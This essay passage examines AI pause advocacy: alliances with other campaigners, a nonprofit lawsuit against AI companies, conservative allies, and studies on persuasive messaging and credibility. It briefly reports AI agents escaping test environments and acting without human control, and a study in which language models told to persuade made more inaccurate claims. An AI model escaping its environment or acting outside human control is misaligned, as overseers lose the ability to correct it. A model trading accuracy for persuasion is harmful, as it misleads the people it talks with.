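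Supporters of broad alliances can fairly cite these cases, since all of these people were already campaigning on AI for other reasons when they took up the larger danger. But they cite AI agents that escaped from their test environments and the alarm of people inside the companies, and none of them describes reasoning from present harms to extinction. In Common Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here*, a veteran peace activist whose wife had worked on AI's dangers for years wrote that those dangers had seemed abstract until the summer's cybersecurity incidents made them concrete. Miller's critic on LessWrong could therefore cite the same cases as examples of people who changed their demands when they got a more accurate picture.

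Earlier campaigning probably helped in a more practical way. Food & Water Watch already had a list of supporters who were angry about AI, a form for writing to Congress and a friendly senator, so it could act within days. A group that had never thought about AI would have needed months. But the group's new position has a weakness, because it rests on the testimony of people the group calls reckless. If Altman announced next year that the danger had passed, a supporter who had heard only the quotations would have no argument of her own to answer him with.

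Public opinion favors the alliance-builders somewhat more than Miller's critic would expect. Shortly after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters on it, and Common Dreams reported that over two-thirds agreed with pausing AI development until guardrails were in place and banning superintelligence. Presumably few of them had studied the control problem. Agreeing with a pollster is easy, though, and support might shrink once opponents described the drawbacks.

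Bernie Sanders himself mixes the reasons for a pause. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, published by his Senate office, moves from electric bills and scarce water straight to Geoffrey Hinton's warning about extinction. In a Senate speech on 2 December, reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he put extinction first and also cited polls showing that most Americans oppose data centres in their communities. The polls show that voters distrust the industry, but if Masley reads the Heatmap answers correctly, they don't show that voters share Sanders's fear of extinction. He plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill in January, and its progress will give a better idea of how many opponents of data centres will support it.

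### One demand, several reasons

The lawsuit in the last row of the table is the clearest case of allies asking for exactly the same thing for different reasons. On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the children's safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco. Public Citizen announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

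Their spokespeople had different concerns. Brooke Istook of Heat Initiative talked about chatbots that had pushed children towards suicide. In the press release printed in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable mentioned jobs, schools and "what families pay to keep the lights on". But they all put their names to the same complaint, which is based on catastrophic risk. According to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, the complaint cites recent incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, and statements by company insiders about the possibility of everyone on the planet dying.

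This is almost the reverse of a conflationary alliance. The plaintiffs have stated in writing what they want stopped and why, and a judge will hold them to it. They didn't need to share a main concern, but each had to be willing to argue for the pause advocate's reason in court. The arrangement works better for four organisations with lawyers than for a crowd, and a court may well refuse to freeze an entire industry.

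### Allies on the right

The question of how long an ally will stay came up more sharply on LessWrong in 2025, after speakers at the National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, attacked the AI industry. One reader listed about a dozen of their complaints, at least one of which was that technology might destroy humanity. The list also included mass unemployment, "UBI-based communism" (a universal basic income paid to people who had lost their jobs to AI), the suppression of conservative opinions, sexualised chatbots, assaults on the Judeo-Christian faith, and rule by Silicon Valley executives with no loyalty to the nation.

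The reader thought this gave pause advocates a lot they could use, especially the idea that the industry should not rule people without accountability or wreck everything to beat China. Conservatives also had far more power at the time than the researchers who worry about biased algorithms. Another participant was happy for conservatives to support "stop building AGI", meaning human-level AI, "for whatever reason", since allies don't have to agree about everything.

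A sceptic answered that almost none of the complaints concerned AI safety, and that the speakers seemed to want to protect particular jobs and values. Such people might restrict where companies use AI but not what AI those companies build. The sceptic would rather ally with the fairness researchers, who share more of the safety agenda, and saw conservatives as useful mainly for breaking ties on single issues.

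Someone else worried about betrayal, since an alliance needs some confidence that the shared interest will last. This person thought many of the speakers were simply annoyed that chatbots took the other side in the culture war, and would "sing another tune" if the chatbots changed sides. The same person would have trusted religious leaders more, expecting them to hold to human dignity as a principle. A company could quickly make its chatbot more conservative, but it couldn't remove an objection based on human dignity by retraining the model.

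The evidence since then is mixed. Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, is a Republican strategist, and he is now suing the AI companies alongside Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded. But Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, dismissed Amodei's "sci-fi warnings" as a way to rig the rules in Anthropic's favour. Wilcox distrusts Anthropic, as the NatCon speakers do, but concludes that Washington should be more suspicious of AI regulation and of limits on selling chips to China.

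Supporters' reasons for a pause matter most on the question of China. PauseAI wants an international agreement, and the LessWrong sceptic pointed out that some nationalists want the United States to leave the United Nations, so they are unlikely to campaign for a joint system to control the world's computing power. A nationalist might vote for strict export controls because they hold China back, but the same motive would give him a reason to oppose a treaty that required the United States to stop too.

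## What is known about exaggeration, persuasion and credibility

An advocate who borrows an ally's argument assumes that the ally's subject persuades people more than extinction does, and that she won't lose credibility later if his facts turn out to be wrong. Researchers have tested the first assumption several times since 2025. Most of the evidence on the second comes from other fields, such as climate campaigning.

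### Extinction against other messages

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran the most relevant experiment in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by the founder of a technology company, summarises it. The group preregistered its analysis, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, and then measured how willing they were to act. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

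A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so the 14 doesn't mean that extinction moved 14% of readers. Besides stating their intentions, participants could sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did. But signing a petition during a survey is easy, and regulation is a much weaker demand than a pause.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People also responded more to harms happening now and to harms to others they feel responsible for. But a different issue may frighten people most. Transformer reported that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

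These results favour the ally who talks about the environment, at least in Britain. But they compare subjects, and an advocate could raise the environment by talking about the Memphis turbines without mentioning the bottle.

Americans seem to find extinction an equally weak theme. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last overall.

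Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in their abstract that extinction did worst in every demographic group, but their results placed it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Their method also makes someone who finds all four messages alarming call one of them the least compelling, so a message can come last and still persuade. They used only three messages per theme, and a single odd one, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health.

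They didn't test environmental messages, so their study can't show how the bottle claim would do in the United States. Their focus groups may help explain why jobs scored only 58 in Britain. People cared a lot about work but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Some allies worry instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, published in PNAS in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, and others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants remained more worried about present harms, according to a University of Zurich news release. Reading a few headlines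 in a survey is much less exposure than years of campaigning, but the result gives allies concerned about present harms, such as illustrators, less reason to object to campaigning about extinction.

People citing this research already give conflicting figures. The LessWrong post says a Seismic Foundation survey found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite the foundation's 2025 survey, among others, as evidence that such concern has held steady at around 60%. The two figures may come from different questions. An advocate who wants to tell her colleagues that the extinction message is failing should check whether they do before she quotes either.

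### Why extinction might do better than it scores

In a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute article explaining superintelligence. Afterwards 52% reported being moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Asking people how far an article has changed their minds tends to overstate its effect. Still, the argument from extinction has several steps, so it may take three minutes to explain, while a message about children takes one sentence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the British participants also spent time reading.

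Another possibility is that many people accept the risk but have more pressing concerns. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why people rejected the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common objection was that other things mattered more, which younger people said more often than older ones (43.3% compared with 27.8%). Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Taking up an ally's more urgent issue might help with people who have other priorities, but it would do little for those who don't believe AI would cause extinction.

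The news has also changed since most of this research was done. Fortune (2026) wrote that earlier alarms, such as co-founder Ilya Sutskever's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, had remained reference points for years but had not had the effect of Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the British experiment since then.

The polling firm Engagious tested messages in July and August 2026, as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was becoming public. Focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned dials to show how they felt as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that worked with all four groups. It starts with present problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves to the Hugging Face attack and ends with future catastrophe.

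Focus groups can't show how many people a story would persuade, and the aim here was support for "safety guardrails", a much vaguer demand than a pause. But the story includes catastrophe, which satisfies PauseAI's rule against hiding it. A careless speaker would put the claim about a bottle of water in the item about data centres.

Not all the research recommends alarm. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to explain social issues to the public, tested ways of talking about AI on 8,255 people across the United States. Its report, *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm. This advice counts against blaming billionaires and against saying that superintelligence will certainly kill everyone. But FrameWorks wanted to build support for designing AI well, so its advice may not suit people who want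 to stop AI.

### Whether false claims persuade better

None of the studies of AI messages tested the bottle claim against a true claim on the same subject, so they cannot show whether it works because it is false. The closest evidence comes from research on persuasion by chatbots.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest such study in Science in 2025. Almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 460,000 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence.

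The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from about 78% to 62%. This need not discourage honest campaigners, because telling a model to make things up made it less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive. The number of specific claims seems to have persuaded people, and a model that rapidly produces many claims gets more of them wrong.

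A human advocate has the same incentive to cite many figures, but she can check them beforehand. A few true ones may work as well, such as Google's permit to draw about as much water in Cerrillos as all the residents use. The comparison is imperfect because the models talked with one person at a time for several minutes, with no opponent to rebut them, whereas a campaigner has to defend her claims in a debate with an industry spokesman.

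Exaggerating how soon AI will transform the economy doesn't seem to gain much either. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that put the arrival of transformative AI at dates from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their work but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. If people respond to forecasts of extinction in the same way, an advocate who says three years when she believes fifteen would be risking her reputation for a very small effect.

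*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment in which every story about harm from AI raised concern, but stories with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than stories about statistics. The difference seemed to come from how vivid readers found the stories. AI has already harmed real people, so an advocate can tell a vivid story without inventing a victim.

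A campaigner can mislead people even with a true story. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so his case leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They recommend such stories for raising the political profile of AI "regardless of how common they may be", so part of the effect they recommend comes from the error they describe.

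Under the stricter honesty norms, an advocate who tells the story should also say how rare such cases seem to be. That might make the story less persuasive, and nobody appears to have measured by how much.

### What it costs to be caught

In November 2009 someone published just over 1,000 emails taken from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and critics accused the scientists of manipulating data. Several inquiries found no fraud. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and early 2010, and found that trust in scientists as a source of information on global warming had fallen by about nine percentage points. They linked part of the fall to the emails, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. The recession and a cold winter may also have contributed.

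Trust fell largely among people already inclined to doubt the scientists, so a pause campaign caught making a false claim may keep most of its supporters. But trust fell even though inquiries cleared the scientists. An inquiry would not clear a pause group that had knowingly printed the bottle claim, and such a group also needs conservative votes in Congress.

Campaigns have sometimes succeeded for decades despite exaggerating. Opponents of genetically modified crops warned of health dangers that scientific bodies have not confirmed, and European governments stopped approving new crops for several years around 2000. Europe still grows only about 0.1 million hectares of them a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Other things helped the campaign, including public anger over mad cow disease, but the case still counts against the claim that exaggeration always fails.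 Kaufman cited this campaign as one that had done real harm, so he could accept that it succeeded and still refuse to copy it.

Admitting a weakness hurts persuasion less than campaigners might think. A 1999 review by the persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 comparisons between one-sided messages and messages that mentioned opposing arguments. Messages that raised an opposing argument and answered it were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones (a correlation of about 0.08), while those that left it unanswered were slightly less persuasive (about −0.05). If half of all listeners agreed overall, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that roughly 54% agreed after the message that answered the objection and 46% after the one-sided message.

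If a moderator asks an advocate about the bottle claim and she says only that the figure is much too high, she makes an unanswered concession. She could answer it by adding that a big site can still strain a small town's supply. But O'Keefe was studying people who concede points against their own case, and the case for a pause doesn't depend on water, so her concession hurts her ally rather than her.

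People also seem to forgive uncertainty when a speaker describes it fairly. Lauren Howe and colleagues showed a national sample of Americans scientists' predictions of sea level rise. Giving both the best and the worst case increased trust in the scientists, while giving only the worst case did not. The gain disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to predict. On this evidence, an advocate can safely give a range for the risk of extinction, but she may lose people's trust if she adds that nobody really knows.

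### When the fault is an ally's

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg studied whether one group's behaviour hurts another in the same movement. In two experiments published in 2022, with nearly 2,800 participants, they described a moderate campaign group on animal rights or climate change and varied the tactics and aims of a second group. When the second group used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more and saw it as more reasonable by contrast. Extreme aims with ordinary tactics didn't have this effect.

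Surveys of real protests are broadly reassuring too. In 2022 the polling company YouGov ran three national surveys of about 2,000 people each, the first before the campaign group Just Stop Oil began a wave of disruptive protests and the second during it. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss* reports that public support for climate policies held up. In a later study, many of the same researchers surveyed people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway, and support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%.

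So Pull the Plug's activists probably did PauseAI little harm when staff dragged them out of the technology dinner. False claims may work differently, because people can see which group is blocking a road but can't see that a water figure is false until someone tells them. If the advocate stays silent, they can't tell that she knows it is false. Giving the correct figure might help her through the same contrast that helped the moderate group. This is speculation, because the experiments tested tactics rather than false claims, and participants knew they were judging two separate organisations, which is less obvious when the groups share a stage.

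### How opponents use it

Andrew Ng's letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, shows how an opponent can treat everyone who worries about AI as one campaign. He wrote it in 2026, the week the White House proposed a federal framework that would override many state AI laws. He described a large study by "a UK group" that tested messages "designed to raise alarm about AI". According to Ng, the study found that the extinction message largely failed, messages about AI warfare and the environment did better, and messages about job loss and harm to children moved people to act. He warned readers to expect a flood of messages about warfare and the environment.

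Ng didn't name the study, but it was almost certainly Social Change Lab's, given the date, the country and the results for weapons, environment and extinction. His summary is fair, except perhaps on children, since the experiment didn't cover children and AI companions, according to the LessWrong post. Jobs and children did best in the American study by Trippenbach and colleagues, so Ng may have conflated the two studies.

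He is partly right about the group's purpose, since these researchers were plainly trying to help campaigners. In its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab said it would identify messages that increased people's intention to act and advise at least two AI advocacy organisations. In an essay for Waging Nonviolence (2025), a member of the group offered its research as a source of insights for a future AI safety movement.

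Social Change Lab tested concerns that many people already hold, so "designed to raise alarm" is unfair if it means that the group made up frightening claims to see which ones worked. Ng himself calls several of these concerns serious, saying that he finds AI warfare alarming and that any job losses are tragic. The group's problem was that people were already alarmed but weren't acting. It also promised to publish everything openly, which a propagandist would be unlikely to do.

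Supporters of AI also test messages, so any objection that testing is manipulative in itself applies to them too. *Persuasion with Precision*, by the consultancy Teneo, tested several arguments for AI on the British public and found that only one changed minds. Telling people how AI could improve public services, especially the National Health Service, raised support from 45% to 56%. Teneo called the first figure "referendum-losing" and the second "referendum-winning".

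Ng's better question is whether a group keeps a consistent position or promotes whatever concern will sway the public at that moment. A pause group would fail this test if it read the British results and replaced warnings about extinction with warnings about water on all its leaflets. It would also break PauseAI's rule against self-censorship. A group that always states its main fear and adds other worries it sincerely holds would pass.

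His letter also confirms part of what Masley fears about credibility. Ng pointed out that the public thinks data centres are far worse for the environment than they are, and that companies had blamed AI for layoffs it didn't cause. He attributed both to propaganda from an "anti-AI coalition", then supported the federal plan to override state laws that limit AI development. He did not distinguish the people who had spread the false claims from those who had not. He expressed respect for sincere fear of extinction, but still supported overriding the laws that people with that fear want.

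He also wrote that his community had fortunately "beat back" the extinction argument. A few months later it was in the headlines again.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose blog AI Panic had drawn Ng's attention to the study, had been making a similar complaint for years. In an account summarised by the newsletter Ben's Bites, she objected that two small AI safety groups, Campaign for AI Safety and Existential Risk Observatory, had tested which phrases worked on whom and found that "dangerous AI" did better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

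Weiss-Blatt had a stronger case against "The AI Dilemma", a 2023 talk by Tristan Harris, known for the film *The Social Dilemma*, and his colleague Aza Raskin. They repeatedly said that half of more than 700 leading researchers had put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, she examined the survey's data and called this false. About 700 people took part, but only 162 answered the question about losing control, and their median answer was 10%. An honest version would have sounded nearly as alarming, but a critic could use the version they gave to call the whole enterprise "Panic-as-a-Business". In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) again accused people who warn about AI of misinformation, this time over a new documentary.

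Opponents also use individuals' actions against the campaign. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", according to an excerpt in Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026).

In none of these cases did an opponent clearly use an ally's false figure about water or jobs to discredit a named pause group. Ng comes closest, but he blamed a coalition and named no groups. Harris and Raskin made their own mistake, about a survey on the danger they were warning of. Errors like that may be the larger risk for pause advocates, who are more likely to quote a survey of AI researchers than an estimate of water use.

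### What nobody has measured

No study described here measured how leaving an ally's false claim uncorrected affects a pause group's credibility. A researcher could test this fairly simply by showing participants a short panel discussion in which a campaigner makes the bottle claim and a pause advocate repeats it, stays silent or corrects him. In a fourth version, the campaigner wouldn't mention water. All participants would then learn that the claim is false and say how much they trust the advocate's warning about extinction.

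If silence cut the share who trusted her from 50% to 45%, the researcher would need about 1,560 people for each version, or 6,240 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Social Change Lab seems to have budgeted about $4 for each participant, and at that rate recruiting them would cost about $26,000.

The same experiment could show whether the ally's supporters turn against an advocate who corrects him, a risk that defenders of silence often mention. It couldn't show what happens over several years, when a government has to defend a pause and opponents have had time to check every claim that helped to win it. No one has followed up with the people who signed the British petition to see whether those who signed after reading about the environment would support stopping AI development. According to the LessWrong post, there has been no representative experiment of this kind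 in the United States, where the largest companies are and where Congress has two of the bills.
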